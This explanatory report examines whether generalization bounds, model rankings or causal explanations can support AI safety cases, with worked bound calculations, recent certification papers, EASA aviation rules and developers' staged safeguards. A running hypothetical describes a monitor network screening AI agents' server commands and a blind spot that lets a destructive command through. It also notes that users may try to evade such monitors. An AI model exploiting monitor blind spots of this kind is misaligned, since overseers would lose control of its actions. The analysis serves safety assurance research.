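# Bounds, rankings or causal explanations: what AI safety assurance needs from generalization theory

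## What generalization theory offers and what a safety argument needs

Generalization theory is the part of machine learning theory that studies why a trained model performs well or badly on data it has not seen. Its classical results predate deep learning. The theory matters to AI safety because developers can test a system in only a limited number of situations, and people then use it in far more. Anyone who calls the system safe is inferring from the tested situations to the untested ones, and generalization theory is the obvious place to look for a justification.

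Generalization theory might provide a numerical bound on how often a model errs, a correct ranking of models and training methods, or a causal explanation of what training produces and why. A theory that provides one of these may not help with the others.

### Training error, new data and bounds

To build a spam filter, a developer collects 10,000 emails, labels each one as spam or not, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the filter until its outputs mostly match the labels. The filter's training error is the fraction of those 10,000 emails that it gets wrong after training. Users care instead about its error rate (ε) on emails that arrive later. A filter that had memorized the 10,000 emails word for word would have a training error of zero but might do no better than a coin toss on new emails.

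Using yesterday's emails to predict how well a spam filter will work on tomorrow's requires an assumption that links the two. The usual one is that all the emails, seen and unseen, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they come independently from one source, the training distribution. Theorists often build this assumption into the definition of generalization. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), which proposes a new theory of deep networks, defines generalization as accurate prediction on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. But the emails the filter receives in use come from the deployment distribution, which may differ from the training distribution, for example because spammers change what they write once filters catch the old wording. Such a difference is called a distribution shift.

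A generalization bound is a theorem that, under the i.i.d. assumption, sets an upper limit on the error on new data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives one version: the expected error is at most the training error plus a term for how far the model can be compressed. Other versions measure complexity differently but depend on much the same quantities, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists as the number of examples, the complexity of the set of candidate models, and the level of confidence. The level of confidence matters because the 10,000 emails might, by chance, be unrepresentative. The confidence parameter (δ) caps the probability that such a sample makes the bound fail, so with δ at 5%, the bound may fail for at most one sample in twenty.

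Accounting for complexity is the hard part. If the builder had fixed the filter before the 10,000 emails came in, then by elementary statistics its true error would be at most 1.2 percentage points above the error observed on them (with δ at 5%). But training chose this filter because it did well on these very emails, and among many candidates some will do well by luck. The bound therefore has to cover all the candidates at once. With a million candidates, the margin grows from 1.2 points to 2.9, which is still tolerable.

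For deep neural networks, which often have far more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) than training examples, the margin can be too large to be useful. With one million 32-bit parameters and still 10,000 emails, the same count over every possible setting of the network gives a margin of about 3,300 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, this bound is vacuous, meaning it adds no information.

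Subtler classical tools have similar problems. Many of them depend on what a set of models *could* fit, and Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, recall the finding that did most to discredit this approach: networks can fit random labels and yet generalize on natural data. A network flexible enough to learn 10,000 labels chosen by coin toss can memorize any labels for the same examples, so a bound based only on its flexibility has to allow for a worst case that does not happen with real labels. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes another departure from classical theory, called double descent, in which the error on new data first rises as models grow, as the theory predicts, but then falls again once they are large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

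Theorists draw different lessons from this. Wilson thinks nothing needs rethinking. Older frameworks such as PAC-Bayes weight candidates unequally, by a preference the analyst fixes before seeing the data, and they give non-vacuous bounds even for models with billions of parameters. This works because of inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Wilson's example is a polynomial of order 150 rather than a neural network. With a penalty that increases with the order of each term, it can fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data reasonably well.

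Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a bias toward simple functions is an important part of the answer. They want to know how training produces that bias, and they expect the explanation to resemble physics, with accurate predictions of average behavior rather than rigorous worst-case bounds. The two camps mostly agree on the facts but want different things from a theory.

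### Three goals, and one model that separates them

A numerical guarantee bounds how often a model will err, a ranking shows which of several models or recipes is better, and a causal explanation covers why training produced a behavior and what it would do elsewhere. According to Zhang and Louis, classical theory pursued tight guarantees and explanation together, but in deep learning the two aims have become separate. They advise reading most bounds for modern networks as generalization measures, which help to compare models, rather than as certificates, which can be relied on for a particular model.

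An invented example shows how much the goals can differ. A company lets AI agents administer its servers. A second network, the monitor, reads every command an agent proposes and either allows or blocks it. Engineers trained the monitor on 50,000 commands from the company's logs, after staff had labeled each one harmless or destructive.

Suppose a theorist correctly certifies, with 95% confidence, that the monitor errs on at most 4% of commands from the same source as the log. The engineers also have a rival monitor, trained with a different recipe, whose certified limit is 6%. They can't decide which to install from the certificates alone, because each gives only an upper limit on the error rate. The rival's true error rate might be 1% while the first monitor's is 3%.

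Suppose the engineers instead have a generalization measure, such as a norm of the network's weights, that ranks twenty versions of the monitor in the right order. The best version scores 310 and the worst 480. The ranking is enough to choose a version, but a score of 310 isn't an error rate, so it doesn't show whether even the best version is good enough to use.

A third researcher studies the training. She finds that nearly every destructive command in the log contained the word "delete", and that the monitor learned to rely on that word because no simpler rule fitted the data. She correctly predicts that the monitor will pass a command that overwrites a customer's backups with zeros, although nobody has tried one. The engineers needed to know this more than anything else found out about the monitor, and neither the 4% certificate nor first place in the ranking ruled it out. But she cannot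 give the monitor an error rate, because that depends on how often agents will issue such commands, which she cannot learn by studying the training.

Real theories differ in much the same way. Zhang and Louis favor a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training data. Across three standard image datasets, it stays close to the actual error and correctly ranks the datasets by difficulty, while a well-regarded rival bound, computed from the trained weights, is nearly identical for all three. But the favored bound does not depend on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. As Zhang and Louis acknowledge, this means it cannot reflect how training procedures influence generalization, which is what the third researcher studied.

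### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe in a particular context of use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument that links the evidence to it. The method formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it. For the server company, the claim might be that its agents will not destroy customer data. The context would specify the servers, the agents' permissions and the length of the trial, because a claim without these would cover situations that nobody has examined. The evidence would include the test results, the certificate and the training records, and the argument would be the reasoning that leads from them to the claim.

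Newcomers to the method tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no reasoning to connect the two. They compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and the fact that test planes did not crash is only one part of the case. A clean test record for the monitor does not explain why untested commands should turn out like the tested ones, and generalization theory would have to supply that explanation.

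The early proposal *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable. A risk threshold makes that decision explicit by stating a maximum probability and severity of harm, above which a system may not be used. Aviation regulators set theirs as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief calls such thresholds the most direct link between risk and its effect on society, but says they are hard to apply to frontier AI, which lacks the historical data and well-understood failure modes of aircraft.

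In early 2025 developers mostly relied on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is an ability that could make a system unacceptably risky without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

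Capability thresholds and risk thresholds require different evidence. A few successful break-ins can show that a model has a capability, but a risk threshold requires an estimate of how often harm will occur over the whole period of use and how severe it will be. Capability thresholds only postpone that estimate, because "sufficiently minimized" is an unquantified judgment about risk.

### Safety cases at the developers

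Frontier developers already use safety cases, at least in outline. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, adopted a research agenda on them in 2024. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes a commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels.

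OpenAI began to move in the same direction in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the company's safeguards and divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. A model moves to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence is insufficient OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

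The emphasis on training partly addresses a criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who found that safety cases for frontier AI dealt mostly with the moment of deployment. Safety cases that developers write only at that point can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision.

OpenAI also relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research, according to 日本時事新聞, it relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. At release, it relies more on alignment. A safety case for release would therefore depend on how the model behaves with users and tasks far more varied than those its developer tested, and release is when the model encounters the most of these untested situations.

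### Where the positions divide

Whether a guarantee can help there depends on distribution shift. The monitor's 4% ceiling holds for commands like those in the log. Next month the agents may have new tools, or a user may try to evade the monitor, and then the i.i.d. assumption behind the ceiling will be false. Defenders of certificates have to show either that a guarantee can still hold after such changes or that a safety case can benefit from one that doesn't.

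Rare catastrophic errors are a separate problem, which would remain even if the distribution of commands never shifted. At 100,000 commands a day, an error rate of 4% means 4,000 wrong verdicts a day. The rate is the same whether all 4,000 are harmless commands that the monitor held up for a minute or one of them is a command that wiped the backups. A risk threshold concerns events like the loss of the backups, and estimating the probability of such an event from the error rate takes further assumptions. Researchers disagree about whether those assumptions are defensible.

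A causal explanation seems to avoid both problems, because the mechanism it describes remains part of the model in new situations and can help identify the particular error that matters. But the example simply stipulated that the researcher who noticed the word "delete" was right. In practice, people can construct an explanation for almost any behavior after they have seen it. The case for explanations therefore depends on how often they have predicted what a real network would do in a situation that nobody had tested.

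## The case for numerical certificates

Suppose the server company asks an insurer to cover the loss of customer data. The insurer's staff did not see how the engineers trained the monitor, cannot judge their theories about what it learned, and have good reason not to take the company's word for either. They can use a number if the company states the assumptions behind it and an independent party can repeat the calculation.

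Defenders of certificates also value that a generalization bound holds whatever procedure produced the model. An auditor needs the final model, the sample of data, the score on that sample and a proof, but does not need to know whether the engineers used reinforcement learning, copied a larger network or adjusted the monitor by hand.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) call their version of this goal "verified specialization". A company adapts an open model to one narrow task and, before deploying it, obtains a lower limit on its accuracy on new cases from the training distribution. Their method is for reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as math problems and code. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training, and no earlier method gave a non-vacuous bound for it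 for models with billions of parameters.

### How the compression bound works

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far a lucky sample is likely to overstate a model's accuracy. It applies when the developers fixed the model before anyone drew the test prompts and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probability that the average score on m independent prompts exceeds the true average by t or more is then at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). For 10,000 emails and a δ of 5%, the margin is the spam filter's 1.2 percentage points.

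Training uses the data to choose the model, so the margin has to cover every candidate the training could choose. PAC-Bayes bounds express the analyst's preference among candidates, fixed in advance, as a weight P(h) for each candidate h. The weights add up to at most 1, and the bound for each candidate may fail with probability at most δ·P(h), so the chance that any of the bounds fails is at most δ. In the margin, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ), so candidates with larger weights have smaller margins.

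In the compression form of the bound, the weight P(h) depends on the length of the model's description, and each extra bit halves the weight. At most 2^C models have a description of exactly C bits, so when C is small, few candidates could have scored well by luck. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description in general, but any file from which one can rebuild the model will do, since a longer file only loosens the bound. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The second term is small and accounts for marking where the file ends.

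Language models add a complication because they draw each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the scores they compute. A model's answer to the same prompt may get a 1 on one attempt and a 0 on the next, and the odds depend on the model, which makes it hard to treat all candidates at once. Zhu and colleagues get around this with a known equivalence called the Gumbel-max trick. If you add random numbers from a certain distribution to the scores and pick the token with the highest total, every token has exactly the same chance as under ordinary sampling. The prompt and the random numbers then fully determine each model's answer. Since the random numbers do not depend on the model, the proof can treat them as part of the sample, like the prompts.

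Hoeffding's inequality then applies a second time, to all the attempts together. With n attempts per prompt, this adds another margin, which is √n times smaller than the margin for the prompts. Each margin gets half of δ. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true reward ≥ measured reward − (1 + √(1/n)) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

for rewards between 0 and 1. The measured reward is the average score on the training prompts, and the true reward is the expected score on new prompts from the same distribution.

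With a description of 6,000 bits (an illustrative figure), 456,285 prompts, 64 attempts at each and a δ of 5%, the three terms in the numerator are 4,159, 17 and 3.7, which add up to about 4,180. Dividing by 2m, or 912,570, and taking the square root gives 0.068. The factor for 64 attempts is 1.125, which brings the penalty to 0.076. If the model solved 70% of its training problems, the certified lower bound on its accuracy on new ones would be 62.4%.

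Nearly all of that penalty comes from the length of the description. With a δ of one in a million instead of 5%, the penalty is still 0.076, though the smaller δ protects only against an unlucky draw, not against a wrong assumption about where the prompts came from. To halve the penalty, a developer needs four times as many prompts or a description with about a quarter of the bits.

### A certificate for a model with four billion parameters

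Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Because the base model stays fixed, the file only has to describe what training changed. The file for an ordinary fine-tuned model would still be far too long, so they shortened it by using the fact that the bound doesn't depend on how the model was produced.

They first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher", which added a fairly large set of adjustable weights to the base model. The teacher could have as many weights as it needed because it didn't have to be certified. They then trained a "student" with only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities were used to correct it at every token, which gave it much more information than a single right-or-wrong grade at the end. Finally, they rounded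 each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values.

For the math student, recording which value goes where took 7,642 bits, and the five values themselves took 80. The researchers tried ten rounding schemes and reported the best one, which would bias an ordinary test score. Another four bits account for that choice in the bound. The total is 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte.

The study covered four domains: math problems from high-school to International Mathematical Olympiad level, about 505,000 programming tasks, about 439,000 general-knowledge questions, and 2.5 million requests for a database query. In each domain, the certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. To save computation, the researchers scored 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set, which adds about 2.2 points to the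 penalty. With these 2.2 points and the real file size included, the penalty for math is about 11 points.

A certified accuracy above the base model's rules out the possibility that training only taught the student to repeat memorized answers. But the method does not work without the elaborate preparation. Training the tiny add-on directly by reinforcement learning, with no teacher, lowered the bounds by 15 points on average. A standard add-on for the same base model gave only vacuous bounds.

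The certificate covers only the compressed students, which kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. If a company certified a student but shipped the teacher for its higher scores, the certificate would not cover the deployed model. A safety case built on this bound therefore has to name the student as the deployed system and accept the loss in performance.

The proof allows the reward in the bound to differ from the reward used in training, which helps the safety case. An assessor could score the server company's monitor on whether it blocks destructive commands, even if the engineers trained it for something else, as long as someone can compute the score for every case in the sample.

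Zhu and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the guarantee fails under distribution shift unless the developer has labeled data from the new domain. When the researchers supplied such data by testing each student on the other three domains, all twelve bounds were non-vacuous, but three showed no improvement over the base model. The theorem does not cover live tools whose behavior changes over time. Second, many deployed models are orders of magnitude larger than four billion parameters, and nobody has shown that their updates can be shrunk as far without losing too much performance.

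An auditor would also have to check that the base model does not depend on the sampled problems, because the file describes a change to that model. Public math problems can easily end up in a developer's pretraining text. If some of the sampled problems did, the base model already contains information about the sample that is not counted in the 7,726 bits, and the penalty is too small.

### Certifying a model without compressing it

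Most developers will not want to rebuild their model so that a theorem applies to it. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) leave the model of interest (the target) unchanged. They train a simpler surrogate model that has a good bound and measure how often the two models disagree.

Whenever the target is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two models disagree. So the target's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the extra data can be unlabeled. That would help the server company, because its agents produce thousands of commands a day and labeling them takes staff time.

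Bazinet and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using bounds that hold with 99% confidence. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a compressed surrogate gave a certified error of at most 3.45%, compared with 0.50% on a test set. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, the figures were 35.06% and 5.84%. These bounds are loose, but the alternatives for an unmodified network are uninformative. A bound based on how the inputs divide into regions was about 91% for the photographs, roughly the error rate of random guessing, and one based on the norm of the weights exceeded 10²¹ percent.

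Their tightest results, 1.79% for digits and 17.36% for photographs, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data. The remaining labeled examples serve as a test set for the surrogate, so these results come more from ordinary testing than from any theory of complexity. The method also requires a surrogate that is both simple and similar to the target, which the researchers admit can be hard to find for a very complex model. They have applied it to language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, but extending it to models that write text is still only a suggestion.

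The same idea can keep a certificate usable after a small change to the network. Developers often round a network's weights to save memory, and Bazinet and colleagues used disagreement to bound how much rounding can change the error. For two review classifiers rounded to 4 bits, the bound was about 2 percentage points. If the engineers had a valid certificate for the monitor and later rounded its weights, they could add such a bound to the old figure instead of computing a new certificate.

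Another approach that leaves the model unchanged is to measure the complexity of its internal activity. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) attaches a sparse autoencoder to one layer of a language model. The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. If P of the dictionary's M features are ever active, the paper's measure of complexity, the Sparse Semantic Dimension, equals P ln(eM/P). This is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features from M.

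The certificates put an upper limit on a finished model's error in predicting ordinary web text, measured in bits per token, where lower is better. The data are 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens, plus a separate set for finding the active features. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, the measured loss was 7.35 bits and the certified limit was 14.86, just under the 15.62 bits expected from random guessing. The larger Gemma-2B did better. Its measured loss was 6.39 bits and its certified limit was 13.60, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

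The complexity penalty makes up about half of each bound, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that a plain Hoeffding bound would be tighter. It would be much tighter, because its penalty for a fixed model and 70,000 sequences is less than 0.1 bits. They argue that their longer method connects generalization to the structure of the model's representations, whereas a plain test treats the model as a black box. But GPT-2 used 24,390 of the 24,576 features in its dictionary at least once, so over the whole sample there was little sparsity left to explain anything. The calculation also omits a small correction for a quantity estimated from data. Including it would not make either bound vacuous, but an auditor should insist on it, since a certificate with missing terms loses its advantage over expert opinion.

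| Source | What the certificate covers | Data it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy of a compressed student model | The labeled training prompts | Certified accuracy 6–11 points below measured accuracy |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Error rate of an unmodified classifier | Labeled data for the surrogate, plus unlabeled data | Photographs, compressed surrogate: at most 35.06% certified, 5.84% measured |
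| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Text-prediction loss of a frozen language model | Held-out text | GPT-2 Small: at most 14.86 bits certified, 7.35 measured |

Of the three measures, only loss on web text has no obvious bearing on safety. Accuracy and error rate can describe the decisions that matter, such as whether to let a command through.

### When a held-out test does better

A held-out test often gives a tighter number than any of these methods. The test data played no part in choosing the model, so the formula has to cover only one candidate, and the length of its description drops out. A second theorem of Zhu and colleagues gives a penalty of 2.4 points for 4,096 fresh problems with 64 attempts each, compared with 7.6 for the 456,285 training problems in the worked example. If the server company's engineers trained a monitor with a 6,000-bit description on all of their only 50,000 labeled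 commands, the penalty would be about 20 points. Testing on 5,000 commands set aside beforehand would reduce it to 1.7. A training-set bound is still useful when labels are so scarce that setting some aside would noticeably weaken the model, or when nobody can confirm that the test set stayed untouched. Developers who compare dozens of versions on the same test set, and adjust the next version after each score, are in effect training on it. The simple formula then no longer applies, but the compression bound still holds because it covered every candidate before the developers looked at any data.

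### Aviation's attempt to require bounds

One regulator has already asked for generalization bounds. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2). Its objective LM-04 reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under a later objective, the applicant should verify those bounds on test data.

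EASA means a bound on the gap between the error during development and the error in operation. Its example is a classical formula based on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. By that formula, a family with a VC dimension of one million would need about 3.5 billion training examples to bring the bound below 5 percentage points.

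EASA acknowledged in the same document that, for neural networks and other large models, the guaranteed gap is often too wide to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It left room for sharper bounds in future and, in the meantime, allowed applicants to derive theirs from a large, separate test set. Bounds are harder to obtain when the training data have no labels, which was one reason EASA initially limited training on unlabelled data to components of low criticality.

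EASA also commissioned research on how applicants might comply. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports two years of work by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They worked on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. For moderately sized networks, they obtained precise bounds on the gap, which gave some confidence that test performance would persist. The bounds for deep networks were inconclusive.

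The consortium also warned that practitioners misunderstand bounds, and pointed out that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalization. In theory, a network with smaller weights should have a smaller gap between its error on training data and its error on new data. Where the correlation is negative, the network with the better bound tends to generalize worse, so an applicant who used the bounds to choose between two networks would tend to pick the wrong one. Both bounds could still be valid. Bazinet and colleagues computed a norm-based bound of about 300 million percent for the digit network, which is valid because error can't exceed 100 percent.

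The consortium advised treating bounds as one piece of evidence, since they rest on assumptions about data quality. It recommended adding statistical tests, simulated scenarios and conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. It also wanted applicants to examine which cases a model gets wrong, such as the 5% of errors made by a model that is 95% accurate.

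The finding about deep networks is now partly out of date. Zhu and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a network far larger than "moderately sized", but they had at least hundreds of thousands of labeled problems in each domain and designed the training around the certificate. An aircraft supplier with an existing network and a few thousand labeled photographs of dents has neither advantage.

The concept paper was guidance that EASA meant to use as a basis for formal rules. EASA published the first proposal for those rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal keeps the focus on Levels 1 and 2 and covers human factors, ethics and AI assurance, the heading that included LM-04 in the concept paper. EASA planned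 a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation. For a supplier who needs a number for a deep network, the large separate test set that EASA suggested in 2024 remains the more practical route, although demonstrating the low failure rates required in aviation would take a far larger test set than estimating ordinary accuracy.

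## The case for correct rankings of models and training choices

Most decisions in AI development are comparisons. The server company's engineers have to install one of their twenty monitors, and before that they had to choose a network size, a training recipe and a stopping point. They have to make these choices whether or not anyone can give them an error rate. A theory that ranks the options correctly makes each choice less risky, even if its absolute numbers are useless.

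A bound that is 300 percentage points too high for every monitor is vacuous for all of them, but the monitor with the lowest bound may still be the best. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judges bounds by the rankings they produce. The paper also points out that the obvious alternative, a held-out test, gives a precise estimate for one model but doesn't show what effect a wider network or a larger training set would have. A measure that ranked networks correctly across many such changes would capture something broadly true about why they generalize.

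### How to score a ranking

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares two rankings of the same models pair by pair. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) computes bounds for 30 published image classifiers, four of which serve as an example here.

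| Classifier | Bound on the error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 40.1% | 20.3% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 40.5% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-152 (version 2) | 41.8% | 17.7% |
| ResNet-50 (version 1) | 49.8% | 23.9% |

ViT-L/16 has the lowest bound of the four classifiers, but its test error is lower than only ResNet-50's. The bound therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly and two incorrectly, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random guessing about 0. Although the score is positive, an engineer who installed the classifier with the lowest bound would have chosen the third best of the four.

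A measure can also have a fairly high τ without being very useful. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) give the example of a measure that tracks a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. It would score 0.36 in their experiments, where depth had a strong effect. To expose such cases, they compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one training choice, then average over the groups for each choice, and finally over the choices. On this averaged score, called Ψ, the depth-based measure drops to 0.11 because its rankings are random for the other six choices they varied.

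Even a high Ψ does not prove that the measure affects generalization. Using fewer examples per training step, for instance, could lower the measure and improve generalization through separate mechanisms. But a measure that ranks models correctly across all seven choices is less likely to have succeeded because of a coincidence in one of them. Jiang and colleagues call their score only a "small step" toward finding causes.

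### Ten thousand networks, and the objection to averages

Before 2019, researchers usually tested a new measure on a handful of networks. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000, on small photographs of objects and on pictures of house numbers. They varied seven training choices, with three settings for each, which gave 2,187 combinations. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, so that no measure could succeed just by reflecting how well a network had fitted its data. They compared more than 40 measures with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data.

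Some well-known measures ranked the networks backwards. One based on spectral norms, which measure how far each layer can stretch its input, had a Ψ of −0.43. The MLEAP Consortium later warned aviation applicants about this kind of reversal. Parameter count also ranked the networks backwards, since bigger networks tended to generalize better.

Sharpness, the sensitivity of a network's performance to small changes in its weights, gave the best results. One version finds the largest change to the weights, in proportion to the size of each weight, that keeps training error at 10% or less. Its Ψ was 0.52. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues took each network's true gap, added random noise of about 2 percentage points, and scored the result, which had a Ψ of 0.49. In comparisons that change one training choice, sharpness therefore did about as well as a slightly noisy measurement of the gap,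 without using any test data. Across all the networks at once, it did worse than the noisy measurement, with a τ of 0.48 against 0.71.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a good average can hide complete failures. They thought a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction. They took pairs of settings that differed in one choice, such as three layers or four, trained ten networks with each setting, and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change. They then judged each measure by its worst pair. Each of the 24 measures they tested was wrong every time on at least one pair.

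That is a harsh standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues do not expect any theory to hold everywhere. They used the failures to find where a measure works. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. One measure of flatness did well when depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. The effect of width was hard to predict with any measure, partly because it was so small. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 showed a change in the gap large enough to distinguish from noise.

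For safety, their standard is closer to the right one than the average is. The engineers will choose between two particular monitors, and a measure that is right about most other choices can still be wrong about that one.

Zhang and Louis later showed that small changes in training can greatly change a measure. They examined the path norm, which sums the products of weights along every route through a network and was among the better measures in 2019. On pictures of clothing, a standard network trained with one common optimizer on few examples had a path norm of about 100,000. Switching to another common optimizer at the same learning rate reduced it to about 0.1, and a tenfold lower learning rate raised it back to 100,000 or more. The error on new data hardly changed. Zhang and Louis also proved that, for networks whose outputs do not depend on the overall scale of their weights, two different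 training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while measures based on the size of the weights come to differ by orders of magnitude.

### Where a near-perfect ranking came from

Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.99 between their full bound and the test error of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. This is far higher than any correlation in the 2019 comparison. But a second version of their bound, computed from the training data alone, had a correlation of only 0.79 with test error, and so did the training error.

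The two scores of 0.79 agree because the second version is the training error plus a constant. Than and Phan divide the space of possible images into 200 regions. In the version that anyone can compute, the terms added to the training error depend on how many training images fall into each region, not on the model. With their simplest division, these terms add 36.65 percentage points to the training error of each of the 30 classifiers, which leaves their order unchanged. ViT-L/16 therefore has the lowest bound because it has the lowest training error, although it ranks nineteenth by test error.

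The full bound also includes the model's expected error in each region, which Than and Phan estimate because nobody knows it exactly. The added terms correlated with test error at 0.79 when they used training images for the estimate, and at 0.99 when they used ImageNet's validation images, which the models had not trained on. The formula was the same both times, so the improvement came from the held-out images.

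The published test errors in this comparison are errors on ImageNet's validation images. The full bound therefore adds up a model's errors on those images region by region, with different weights, to predict its total error on the same images. A developer who has the images could instead rank the models by counting their mistakes. The regional errors are still useful because they show where a model fails. Than and Phan recommend the computable version for certifying a model and the full one for understanding it.

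### Rankings under distribution shift

All these comparisons used new data from the training distribution. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the 2019 exercise with a distribution shift. They trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and varied the learning rate, optimizer and other choices. They computed every measure from ordinary CIFAR-10 data before testing the networks on corrupted or slightly perturbed versions of the test photographs. The shift changed how the images looked but not their categories.

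Sharpness measures held up best, with many ranking the networks usefully on both clean and corrupted images. Measures based on gradients, and information criteria (which weigh a model's fit against its complexity), were often weak on clean images but informative on corrupted ones, so choosing measures by their record on clean data would have excluded some of these. Calibration measures, which compare a network's confidence with how often it is right, helped mainly with one of the three architectures, where Ψ was 0.36 on corrupted images, compared with 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two. Norm-based measures gave mixed results.

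The measures' reliability also depended on which training choice the engineer was making. In one architecture, many measures were little better than chance at ranking networks with different learning rates, but much better at ranking networks with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups. They scored each pick from 0, for the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, to 1, for the network with the largest. Picks by the best sharpness measure averaged 0.13, against 0.39 for random picks. Picks by accuracy on clean held-out images averaged 0.18, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is not clear that sharpness is better than held-out accuracy for choosing a network. A small gap also doesn't show that a network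 performs well, since a network that does badly on both training images and altered images can have one. The results cover only small convolutional networks and artificial changes to images.

A ranking that holds under one shift in the data may not hold under another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* with two open language model families, OPT and OLMo2. They trained the models on a few dozen examples, up to 128, to judge how two sentences are logically related. They measured accuracy at many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), using one test set similar to the training data and seven that differed from it.

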